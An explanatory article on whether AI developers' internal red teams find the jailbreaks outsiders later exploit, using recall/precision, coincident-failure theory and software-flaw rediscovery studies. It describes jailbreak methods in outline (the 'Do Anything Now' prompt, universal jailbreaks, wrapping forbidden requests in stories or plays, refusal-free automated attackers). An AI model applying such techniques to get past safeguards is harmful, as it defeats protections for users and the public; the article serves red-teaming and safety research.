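# Do Internal Red Teams Find the Failures That Real Adversaries Later Exploit?

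## Red teams, jailbreaks and the question of overlap

Red teaming is the practice of attacking one's own plans or systems to find their weak points before an opponent does. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, trace it to military war games, in which a red team thought like the enemy, and then to computer security, where red teams stage break-ins. AI companies now use it too, mostly on large language models, which generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An internal red team consists of people or programs that work for the developer of the system they attack. A failure is a behaviour that the developer meant to prevent, together with the conditions that cause it. For example, a chatbot might explain how to build a weapon when the user disguises the request.

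In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it wants to work with its partners to find and fix serious weaknesses before malicious actors can exploit them. To succeed, they need to look where attackers will look. A team can spend months on failures that no outsider would have found and still miss one that outsiders find in the first week.

### Jailbreaks and the defences against them

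Developers train their models to refuse requests they consider dangerous. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply anyway, often by surrounding the forbidden request with other text. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a passage that early users of ChatGPT could attach to almost any question to get an answer.

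That passage worked for hacking, weapons and sexual content, which made it a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different forbidden requests. Most jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour or a few. Developers fear universal jailbreaks more because an attacker who has one does not need to find a new jailbreak for each step of a larger plan.

A safety classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so an attacker has to get past both the classifier and the main model. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. A jailbreak may therefore get past a classifier but give access only to routine work inside the margin. This complicates any count of failures, because two jailbreaks that look alike in a report can differ greatly in what they give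 the attacker.

### The work of an internal red team

Microsoft's AI red team, which dates from 2018, had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team decides what to test by asking what damage a system could do in the world and then working backwards to how it could happen. It narrows the list by considering what the model can do and where people will use it. A small model that cannot read encoded text needs no testing against attacks that hide instructions in it, and a given model is less of a worry as a writing assistant than as a tool that summarises patient records. Bullwinkel and colleagues hold that starting from damage ties the findings more closely to real risks. That is plausible, but they argue it from experience and offer no measurement.

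At Anthropic, much of the choice of what to test follows from written policy. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5, a report published with the model in June 2026, describes test requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. For computer crime, staff wrote realistic tasks, such as exploiting known kinds of software flaw and building ransomware. They picked tasks that the company's older models could usually complete, so that an attacker's failure would be due to the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill.

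This first step already limits what the team can find. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, lists as one weakness of in-house red teaming that it favours the developer's categories of harm over those users might name. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, heard something similar in interviews with 17 red teamers and people in related jobs in China. One interviewee worked at a large social media platform, on a system that writes comments under users' posts. Each of the four people on the team monitored an assigned set of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond the listed keywords.

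Testers next create the attacks. Some write them by hand, while others treat the job as a search problem, as did 20 of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed. Most of these were academics, and one pointed out that nobody will ever get through every possible combination of text. People narrow the search in ways that suit them, and 19 of the 22 had studied only single requests, not longer conversations.

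Programs now do much of the searching. Anthropic built an automated attacker from an older Claude model without the usual refusals. It has up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete one of the cyber tasks, and it can go back to an earlier point when the safeguards block it. It completed 5% of the tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7. These figures are attack success rates, the share of attempted attacks that succeed under a stated test procedure. They allow a fair comparison between models but do not show whether an outside attacker with different aims and habits would try the same things.

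A person or a program then has to judge the answers. For a cyber task this can be automated. In the tests that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 describes, an automatic check establishes whether the attacker reached the goal. Conversations are harder to judge. Anthropic's policy experts write a character with aims and tactics, a Claude model plays that character, and a grader scores the whole exchange against a rubric for that type of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues use language models to score simple matters such as hate speech but call in specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. They also repeat their tests, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. To look for gender bias in an image generator, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

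The final steps are repair and retesting. Microsoft's red team only reports what it finds, and the product teams make the changes. For the Phi-3 models, the two sides went through several rounds of attack and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. OpenAI reports in its account of the path to GPT-6 Astra that it used universal jailbreaks from its automated red teaming to extend the coverage of GPT-5.6's safeguards. According to its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI also tested the new model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which shows whether known weaknesses have stayed fixed, and ran new rounds of automated attacks, which are needed to find new ones.

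The red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed often started once the product was finished and release was near, so they had little time. Few of them drew on research about users, and when asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers that did not agree.

### Who meets the failures after release

Hobbyist jailbreakers attack models out of curiosity, for sport or for reputation, and many publish what they find. One person in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues took up red teaming after seeing Reddit users post their conversations with ChatGPT, including detailed answers about robbery. Another had found an anonymous forum whose members discussed how to "tame" a chatbot. Publishing a technique makes it available to people who could not have found it themselves.

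An outside tester is someone not employed by the developer who attacks a system with permission, under contract or for a reward. The reward often comes through a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reported failures. Anthropic runs one with the security firm Gray Swan and also hires testing firms directly. In much of this work, the testers choose their own methods, but Anthropic chooses the tasks they attack based on which harms it thinks matter. The testers therefore only partly represent people who attack without permission.

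Criminals and state groups use jailbreaks to gain money, access or influence, so they have good reason to choose the easiest method that works and keep it secret. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 web pages that appeared to have fooled an automatic detector of phishing, the use of fake pages to steal passwords. The pages' creators had used simple image changes, such as cropping and stretched logos, rather than the mathematically optimised attacks common in the research literature. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise notes that real-world attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. If an internal team judges its work by technical sophistication, its attacks could become less like those of real adversaries as its skills improve.

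Ordinary users are by far the largest group, and they aren't trying to break the system. They encounter failures while asking for help, as when someone in distress turns to a chatbot and gets a reply that makes matters worse. Microsoft's team tests for such cases by playing the distressed user. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who never sought it than when an attacker worked to extract it, and they complain that most safety research still assumes an attacker.

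Each of these groups, like the internal red team, has its own failure distribution, which is its likelihood of reaching each possible failure.

### Recall and precision

The overlap between two groups is the set of failures that both find, or would both find if nobody repaired anything in between. Two shares describe how large it is. Let *I* be the failures that the internal team found and *O* the failures that outsiders reach:

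$$\text{recall} = \frac{|I \cap O|}{|O|} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|I \cap O|}{|I|}$$

Recall is the share of failures found by outsiders that the internal team had already found. Precision is the share of failures found by the internal team that outsiders also find. The two have the same numerator but can differ widely because their denominators differ.

Suppose a company's red team finds 200 failures in a chatbot for tax advice. If the company had released the chatbot without repairs, outsiders would have reached 20 failures in the following year. The team's list includes 18 of those 20, so its recall is 90%. Those 18 are only 9% of the team's 200 findings, so its precision is 9%. Neither figure shows what the two missed failures were, and 90% recall would be a poor result if one of them was a universal jailbreak.

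The condition "without repairs" matters because repairs change which failures outsiders can exploit. Suppose the company fixes all 200 failures the red team found and the fixes hold. Outsiders can then reach only the two that the team missed. Anyone who compares the two lists afterwards will find no failure in common and may conclude that the red team was looking in the wrong place, even though its true recall was 90%. The result also depends on how similar two failures must be to count as the same.

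Developers already judge precision one failure at a time. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. One of its four criteria is discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that takes specialists months to find, and that a trusted tester keeps confidential, scores zero on that criterion. That score is in effect a forecast, which could be wrong, that outsiders are unlikely to find the jailbreak soon.

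### Why software security has the longer record

Software security researchers took up the same question much earlier and have far more data on it, partly because their field is older. Of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, six had worked on red teaming language models for about two years, seven for one year, and many for only a few months.

A software flaw sits in a particular piece of code, so two researchers who report it can usually establish that they found the same thing. A public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, gives individual flaws their own numbers, and a shared scoring system grades their severity. Researchers can use records like these to count how often a second party finds a flaw independently. The maker can also patch flaws one by one. AI products contain ordinary software flaws too. For example, Microsoft's team found an outdated component in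 a video-processing application that could have let an attacker reach internal resources. The engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network, and could then consider the flaw fixed.

A request that draws a harmful answer from a model leaves much more uncertain. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the tester may not know how often the same request, or a similar one, will succeed, or why it succeeded, and that people can disagree about whether the answer was harmful. CNAS attributes part of the difficulty to training, which gives a model only an approximate boundary between what it should answer and what it should refuse. Better data makes the boundary more accurate but never exact. If the boundary is wrong for one wording, it may well be wrong for similar ones, and the person counting has to decide whether a hundred such wordings are one failure or a hundred.

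Repairs are not clear-cut either. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Sometimes the parties disagree about whether there was a failure at all. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anyone calculating recall for that model has to decide first whether to count the case among the failures that outsiders reached.

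## What makes two searches find the same failures

Two people who attack the same chatbot will almost never type the same words, but they may still exploit the same weakness. How much their findings overlap therefore depends partly on what counts as the same failure, and also on whether the same things are easy for both of them.

### Four levels of sameness

Two failures can match at any of four levels. The most specific is the exact text or file used as input. The next is the technique, such as hiding a forbidden request in a story or spreading it over several messages. The third is the underlying weakness, such as a safety classifier that reads each message separately. Several techniques may exploit the same weakness. The broadest is the harm produced, such as a convincing phishing message.

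Suppose an internal red team and a group of outsiders each collect 1,000 successful attacks on a chatbot that should refuse to help with fraud. No text appears in both sets, so the overlap in exact inputs is zero. The outsiders used ten techniques, and the internal team had used four of them, or 40%. Those ten techniques exploit five weaknesses, and the team had found four of these, or 80%, through the same techniques or others. The outsiders' attacks produced phishing messages, fake invoices and forged references, and the team had obtained all three, so the overlap in harms is 100%. The company could truthfully report its recall as 0%, 40%, 80% or 100%, depending on what it counts as the same failure.

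The 100% match on harms is the least informative, because developers usually choose the harms before testing starts, which almost guarantees a match. Exact inputs matter mainly for filters that block listed texts. For repairs, it is most useful to compare weaknesses, because removing a weakness also stops untried techniques that rely on it. But testers of a language model may not know why an attack worked, so counting by technique is often the best they can do.

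*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) measured how much a count of failures in ordinary software depends on the level at which they are counted. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to another program and records which ones crash it. The researchers ran two fuzzers on cxxfilt, a small tool that decodes names in compiled C++ programs, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. They then built 812 versions of the tool from its later history and ran every input on every version. They counted inputs as one bug when a single repair stopped them all from crashing the tool.

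The fuzzers, which compare the parts of the code that each input runs, counted 57,044 of the inputs as distinct. Grouping the inputs by the last three function calls before the crash gave 595 groups, and grouping them by the repair that fixed them gave nine groups. About 16% of the labels based on function calls covered inputs from more than one bug, so anyone who kept one input per label could have thrown away a separate bug as a duplicate.

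AI systems that search for software flaws face the same difficulty. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) records 38 cases in which other models reproduced a defect that one model had found. In 15 of them the crash looked different, so a count by crash would have missed about two fifths of the overlap. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) still counts by crash because analysing every finding by hand would take too long. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes a compromise in which the system treats two crash reports as duplicates if at least two of three language models judge them to be.

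Defining a bug by its fix works less well for language models than for software. A software fix usually removes one bug, but retraining a model or tightening a classifier can stop dozens of unrelated techniques at once. Under this definition, if a classifier blocked every question about computer security, all cyber jailbreaks would count as a single failure.

### How shared difficulty creates overlap

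The theory of overlapping searches grew out of a plan to make critical software more reliable. Several teams would write the same program separately, and a computer would run all the versions and take a majority vote. Engineers hoped the versions would fail independently, so that a failure in one would not make a failure in another more likely.

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that separately written programs almost certainly do not fail independently. They defined an input's difficulty as the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. Failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult. If difficulty varies, one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. For two programs, the probability that both fail exceeds the probability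 expected under independence by the variance of the difficulty.

Two programs can fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five inputs. One makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure, while the four rare ones each have between a 10% and a 70% chance of making a program fail. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but the true figure is 0.37%, or 110 times as high.

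*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods and therefore find different inputs difficult. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) then applied it to two methods of finding faults in one program, which is close to the situation of a red team and outside adversaries.

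Let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that the internal team finds failure *i*, and *b<sub>i</sub>* the probability that outsiders find it. Assume that the two groups do not exchange information. If there are *n* possible failures, the expected fraction that both groups find is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i b_i = \bar{a}\,\bar{b} + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

where the bars stand for averages. The product of the averages depends on how much each group finds in total. The covariance is positive if the failures that are easy for one group tend to be easy for the other, and negative if they tend to be hard. Littlewood and colleagues state their result for missing a fault instead of finding it, but the covariance is the same.

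Two groups search a hypothetical system with 100 possible failures. Each group has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy failures and a 10% chance of finding each of the other 80, so it expects to find 18 easy ones and 8 hard ones, or 26 in all. If the same 20 are easy for both groups, they expect to share 20 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 16.2 easy failures and 80 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8 hard ones, or 17 in all. If their sets of 20 easy failures don't overlap, every failure is hard for at least one group, and they expect to share only 4.2.

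| Which failures are easy | Expected number shared | Share of the outsiders' 26 finds | Covariance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The same 20 for both groups | 17.0 | 65% | +0.102 |
| No relation between the two groups | 6.8 | 26% | 0 |
| A separate 20 for each group | 4.2 | 16% | −0.026 |

The internal team finds 26 failures in every row, so a manager who sees only that total cannot tell whether the team has found most of what outsiders will find or very little of it. Covariance also distorts capture-recapture, which estimates a hidden total from the overlap between two samples.

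When the easy sets are separate, more effort of the same kind helps little. Hiring a second internal team with the same odds as the first raises recall from 16% to 25%, while hiring one with the outsiders' odds raises it to 74%. Littlewood and colleagues prove more generally that if two methods are equally good at finding faults, applying each once leaves fewer faults than applying either one twice.

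They illustrated the model with data from an earlier experiment, in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. The analysis covered 27 students who read the code and 36 who ran tests. In the second program, 85% of the code readers found one fault that 94% of the testers missed. One reader and one tester would both miss a fault 17.9% of the time, compared with 21.7% if the methods were independent. They would also find fewer faults in common than independence predicts. In the first program, however, both would miss a fault 19.9% of the time, compared with 19.4% under independence, so the methods were practically independent. Eight faults per program are too few for precise estimates, but two methods that complement each other on one system clearly need not do so on another.

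Some failures are easy for almost anyone to find because many inputs trigger them. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, every run found the same three of the nine bugs, and more than 12,000 inputs led to each. Only two inputs led to one of the other bugs and ten to another, and no run found all nine. A study of large IBM systems, cited in the 2001 review, found an even wider spread, with a third of the faults each causing trouble only about once in 5,000 years of use.

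By analogy, even two red teams with little in common will probably both find a weakness that any of a thousand wordings can exploit. Whether they both find a narrower weakness depends much more on how similar their methods and aims are.

### What Knight and Leveson found

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, reports the best-known experiment on independence. Twenty-seven students at two American universities wrote the same program without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a reference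 program.

The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher or a conversation between classmates cannot explain them.

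About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. This mistake caused 71 to 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times. A comparison of exact inputs would therefore have shown almost no overlap, even though the four programs had the same weakness.

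Knight and Leveson suggest several explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Alternatively, people may make many individual mistakes that compilers and ordinary tests catch, leaving the misconceptions they share. If the second explanation also holds for AI systems, the failures that survive internal testing will tend to come from assumptions that developers and their testers share. An outsider without those assumptions might find these failures easily. This is an extrapolation, since Knight and Leveson studied people making mistakes in one small program, not people searching for mistakes in a large one.

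Recent experiments with AI programmers gave similar results. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs by themselves. The 48 accepted programs came from five agent systems and used three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs drew the wrong kind of circle around three points. Of the 158 pairs from different agent systems that could be compared, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

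*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. On average, 65.9% of program pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. Using a different model reduced this dependence somewhat, while changing the instructions had almost no effect. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs had the same basic flaw.

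These results suggest that when developers use language models as automated attackers, their searches may well overlap more with those of outsiders who use similar models. If outsiders work by hand or use quite different models, a developer may gain little by only varying the instructions to its own attacker. However, neither study tested attacks on safeguards, and a model that writes predictable programs might still produce varied attacks.

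A second opinion can be useful even when it isn't independent of the first. When Ron and colleagues combined their programs into every group of three and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Similarly, a second red team can find new failures even if it shares many habits with the first.

### How repairs hide the overlap

The formula assumes that nobody repairs anything between the two searches. Complete repairs remove the overlap from the record, as the tax chatbot example showed, and partial repairs reduce it.

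In the earlier case where the same 20 failures are easy for both groups, outsiders find 26 failures if the company repairs nothing, and 17 of them (65%) are on the internal team's list. If the company repairs a randomly chosen half of its team's findings, outsiders find 17.5 failures, of which 8.5 are on the list, so the visible overlap is 49%. If it repairs 90%, the visible overlap falls to 16%. If it repairs everything, outsiders find nine failures, none of them on the list.

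Complete repairs would also bring the visible overlap to zero if the two groups had separate easy sets. Outsiders would then find about 22 failures instead of nine. That difference is evidence about the search, but an observer could easily misread it because the number of failures outsiders find also depends on how many people attack the system and how hard they try.

Records of ordinary software show how hard such data are to interpret. Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, compared faults found before and after release. According to *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that had almost none in operation. The testers may have fixed the faults in those modules, or they may have concentrated on parts that customers rarely used. The totals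 fit both explanations, although the first would mean that the testing had succeeded and the second that it had failed.

The pattern also isn't universal, since two teams repeated the study and both found that the same modules tended to have faults before and after release. The second replication, *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013), covered five consecutive releases of a large telecommunications system. A module can contain many faults, so even these results don't show that customers met the same faults that testers had found.

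Time between two searches can reduce their overlap, much as repair does. In the Windows benchmark, over two in five of the distinct bugs still crashed a version nine months newer, so more than half may no longer have done so. A search of the newer version could not have found all the earlier bugs, however similar the two methods were.

### Four fates of an exploited failure

Incident records are more useful when the developer can compare each exploited failure with its own dated records of tests, repairs and product changes. The comparison can help show whether the team missed the failure, found it but didn't fix it, fixed it incompletely, or could not have found it because it entered the product after testing.

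A missed failure lowers recall and is direct evidence of a gap in the search. The team may not have tested that category of failure, or it may have had, say, a 50% chance of finding the failure and been unlucky. One incident is not enough to tell which, but if several missed failures all involved long conversations or one particular language, an untested category would be the more likely explanation.

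A failure that the team found and the company left in place counts in favour of the search, because the problem arose afterwards. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* that a known flaw does harm only if attackers find it before users have the patch. They report that patching took an average of 81 days for released versions of the Chromium browser and 74 days for Firefox. A company may also postpone a repair because it wrongly expects that nobody else will find the failure.

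Incomplete repairs are harder to recognise. The 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues treats a fault as the set of inputs that stop failing after a successful repair, but a repair can easily cover only some of the inputs that the underlying weakness affects. The classifier Anthropic used blocked over 99% of attempts with the technique from Amazon's researchers, but it may still let a few through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can ban an account that keeps trying, but a high blocking rate alone does not mean the failure is gone.

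Failures can also enter a product after testing ends. A developer may connect a model to a new tool, replace a classifier or release an updated version, and repairs can create new faults. Littlewood and colleagues warn that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad repair can do. To be cautious, they advise treating a repaired program as a new one and relying only on its record since the latest repair. A failure that did not exist when the red team tested the product should not count in the team's recall, though it is a good reason to test again after each change.

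Whether a failure counts as missed or as found but not fully repaired depends on how closely two attacks must match to count as the same. Suppose an internal team gets forbidden advice from a chatbot by placing the request in a short story, and the developer trains the model to refuse such requests. After release, an outsider gets the same advice by placing the request in a stage play. If the developer compares exact inputs, it will record a missed failure and tell its red team to search more widely. If it compares techniques, it will record an incomplete repair and test its next repair against plays, letters and film scripts as well.

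## How often separate researchers find the same software flaw

Software security researchers use the rediscovery rate to measure overlap. This is the share of known flaws that a second party finds independently within a stated time. When the first finder is an internal team and the second is an outsider, the rate approximates the team's precision. It cannot measure the team's recall because it excludes flaws that only outsiders found. Most studies also combine different kinds of finders.

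Early counts of how often separate researchers find the same flaw arose from a dispute over whether looking for flaws does any good. In 2004, Eric Rescorla had argued that attackers were so unlikely to find the same flaws as well-meaning researchers that one could ignore the possibility.

### Counts from public records

A software maker sometimes receives a second report of a flaw while it is still working on a fix, and credits both finders when it releases the fix. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) used these credits to count rediscoveries in Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. The bulletins listed 288 flaws and named a finder for 182 of them. Two or three parties had separately found 14 of those 182 flaws, or 7.69%. Ozment counted a flaw only if at least one finder (two, if there were three) had confirmed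 in a published report or by email that the discoveries were separate.

The other 106 flaws had no credited finder. Ozment presumes that Microsoft found them itself or that someone published them before telling the company. The 7.69% figure therefore probably leaves out most of the overlap between Microsoft's own testers and outsiders, the overlap that matters most for judging an internal team.

The count also depended on how quickly Microsoft released patches, because people have little reason to report a flaw again once a patch is out. In one case, reports of the same flaw arrived on 6 May, 20 June and 7 July 2004, and the patch followed on 13 July. In another, the first report came in about April 2002 and the second in August 2004, so the second would not have been counted if Microsoft had released a patch within two years. Some finders who shared a credit may have found different flaws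 that Microsoft treated as one, but Ozment thinks the rate is more likely too low than too high.

The October 2017 revision of *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, covers a far larger set of 2,679 flaws in four products, nearly all of high or critical severity. A second party had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. Two thirds of the flaws were in Chrome, so the overall rate depends mostly on that browser.

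Herr and colleagues, unlike Ozment, counted the software's maker as a possible finder. For example, Google found a flaw in Chrome's speech recognition on 17 January 2015, and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that collects flaws from researchers, reported it 19 days later. An internal team hopes for this kind of overlap, but the published rates combine such cases with those in which two outsiders found the same flaw.

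The fourth product, the encryption library OpenSSL, had a rate of only 3.5%, or two flaws out of 57. That figure is weak evidence of how often researchers find the same flaw, because OpenSSL's records are poor. A Google researcher and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, yet OpenSSL's list credits only the Google researcher. Where the list named two finders, Herr and colleagues had to infer from the punctuation whether they had worked together, taking "&" between the names to mean separate discoveries and "and" to mean a collaboration.

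Herr and colleagues had reported higher rates in the first version of their paper, published in July 2017, in which 15% to 20% of more than 4,300 flaws had at least two independent finders within a year. They also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days (flaws with no fix because the maker does not know of them) detected in use each year.

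Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted two mistakes later that month in *What You See Is What You Get*. They had treated the "duplicate" label in Chrome's bug database as evidence that separate researchers had found the same flaw, but Google's automatic testing system, ClusterFuzz, had filed many of those duplicates, and others were repeat reports from the same person. They had also applied their rates to an outside estimate of how many flaws the National Security Agency (NSA) held, without knowing whether the agency's flaws resembled the ones in their data. They called that calculation a thought experiment and dropped it from the October version.

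For that version, they checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and kept only reports from different parties. The Chrome rate fell by about three percentage points. The Firefox rate fell from 17.1% to 14.0% after similar checks and the addition of newer data. In July, after a first pass through the corrected data, Herr and Schneier had expected a Chrome rate of only 6% to 9%. The researchers reached three different estimates from the same database within four months, depending on which reports they accepted as duplicates.

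Atefi and colleagues later examined more than 25,000 reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and about 6,000 on Firefox. They separated stable releases, which most people use, from development releases, which mainly testers use. At least two people reported 8.63% of the flaws in Chromium's stable releases and 4.26% of those in its development releases.

In the stable releases, 1,297 outsiders reported flaws, compared with 198 in the development releases. They also had more time to find them, because flaws in stable releases stayed open far longer than the 12-day average for development releases. Allowing for these differences, Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in stable releases are harder to find. A rediscovery rate therefore depends on how many people are searching and how long they have, as well as on how similar their searches are.

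### A private collection of exploits

Public records contain only flaws that someone chose to report. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied flaws that their finders had kept secret. Their employer, the research institute RAND, gained access to data on 207 exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack a system) from a private group they called BUSBY. The data covered 2002 to 2016, and they checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public.

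To calculate a rate, they imagined an owner who checks the collection at regular intervals and discards every exploit that has become public. The median share lost per interval was 5.76% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over all 14 years, about 40% of the exploits became public.

A median can be misleading when losses come in bursts. If a collection loses nothing in three quarters and 8% in the fourth, its median quarterly loss is zero. Ablon and Bogart got a median of zero for 30-day intervals. The yearly losses varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

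They also estimated how long exploits last, using survival analysis, a method from medical research that allows for patients who are still alive when a study ends. A quarter of the exploits became public within about 18 months, and the average life was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. This average assumes that an exploit's risk of becoming public stays constant. At that risk, about 13.5% of exploits would become public each year, more than twice the 5.76% that news reports usually quoted.

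Part of the gap probably comes from using the median. The samples also differ, since the lifetime estimates use 127 exploits while the yearly shares use a larger set that includes exploits of unknown status. The 5.76% figure probably understates the yearly risk for a typical exploit. The 40% figure is also too low as the chance that an exploit becomes public within 14 years, because many exploits were only a few years old when the study ended. By the survival estimates, three quarters become public within about nine and a half years.

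Outsiders cannot check RAND's findings because the data are secret. In an analysis on Flashpoint's website, Risk Based Security called the collision rate "entirely too low even at first glance" and objected that nobody could validate it. The firm could not tell where the exploits came from. It first guessed that the source was a broker or a government-funded workshop, then a defender who had caught them in attacks on its own network. It also pointed out that RAND would usually know when a second finder reported a flaw, but not when that person had discovered it.

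Even if RAND published everything, the data would not show whether a foreign intelligence service had found one of the flaws and used it quietly. Ablon told CyberScoop, for its article *Zero-day study*, that the comparison was only with "what's been publicly disclosed". Clary's Lawfare article *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (2017) argues that public disclosure is therefore a poor stand-in for discovery by an adversary who also keeps the flaw secret, which is what worries critics of secret stockpiles.

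The public rate could overstate or understate how often two secretive groups find the same flaw. Clary suggests that it may overstate the risk, because American agencies and their foreign rivals have different targets and may search different software. Ablon and Bogart think two secretive groups might overlap more than a secretive group and the public do, since secretive groups may use similar techniques. They also say the overlap could be smaller, because such groups tend to stop searching a product once they have a few working exploits for it.

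### Why the figures differ

| Study | Flaws studied | Second discovery | Time allowed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | Another credited finder | Until the patch | 7.69% |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 in four products | Report from another party | Until the patch | 12.7% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Flaws in stable Chromium releases | Report from another person | No fixed limit | 8.63% |
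| Ablon and Bogart | Flaws behind a private group's exploits | Publication by someone else | One year | 5.76% |
| Ablon and Bogart | The same collection | Publication by someone else | 90 days | 0.87% |

Differences in the time allowed for a second discovery explain only part of the spread in estimates. In Herr and colleagues' data, a second party reported 9.5% of Chrome flaws and 20.2% of Android flaws within three months of the first report. RAND's figure for about the same period is 0.87%. An average flaw life of 6.9 years implies 3.5%, which is still well below the Chrome and Android figures.

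A larger part of the difference probably comes from who was searching. Hundreds of bounty hunters search popular browsers, as do the makers' own testing programs, and a match between any two of them counts. In the RAND study, one side of every match was the same skilled group. Ablon and Bogart note that automated testing often finds different flaws than people find by studying the code. Exploits the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, which fits the idea that its own researchers searched in unusual ways, but the group had bought very few.

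The flaws also differ. BUSBY kept flaws that it could turn into working attacks, whereas a bug database includes any reported flaw that its staff judge serious, even if nobody could easily exploit it. Flaws that are easy to find are also more likely to get into a public database, because many people have a chance to report them. A rediscovery rate calculated from such a database will therefore tend to be higher than the rate for all the flaws in the product.

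Severity does not reliably predict which flaws people will find again. Figures that the bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues show a rediscovery rate of 16.9% for its most severe class of flaw and 28.1% for the next. But in the browser data of Atefi and colleagues, critical flaws were among those found again most often, which they think is partly because severe flaws earn higher rewards. Ablon and Bogart compared exploits by type of flaw, operating system and whether the source code was public, and found no significant difference in how long the exploits lasted. With only 127 exploits, they could have missed a moderate difference.

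Two reports of the same flaw are not always independent. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that once someone publishes a flaw, many others search the same part of the code. Herr and colleagues cite two well-known researchers who published several flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner, which showed others where to look. Risk Based Security found a case in which Microsoft credited the same person twice for one flaw, apparently because that person had sold it to two bounty programmes.

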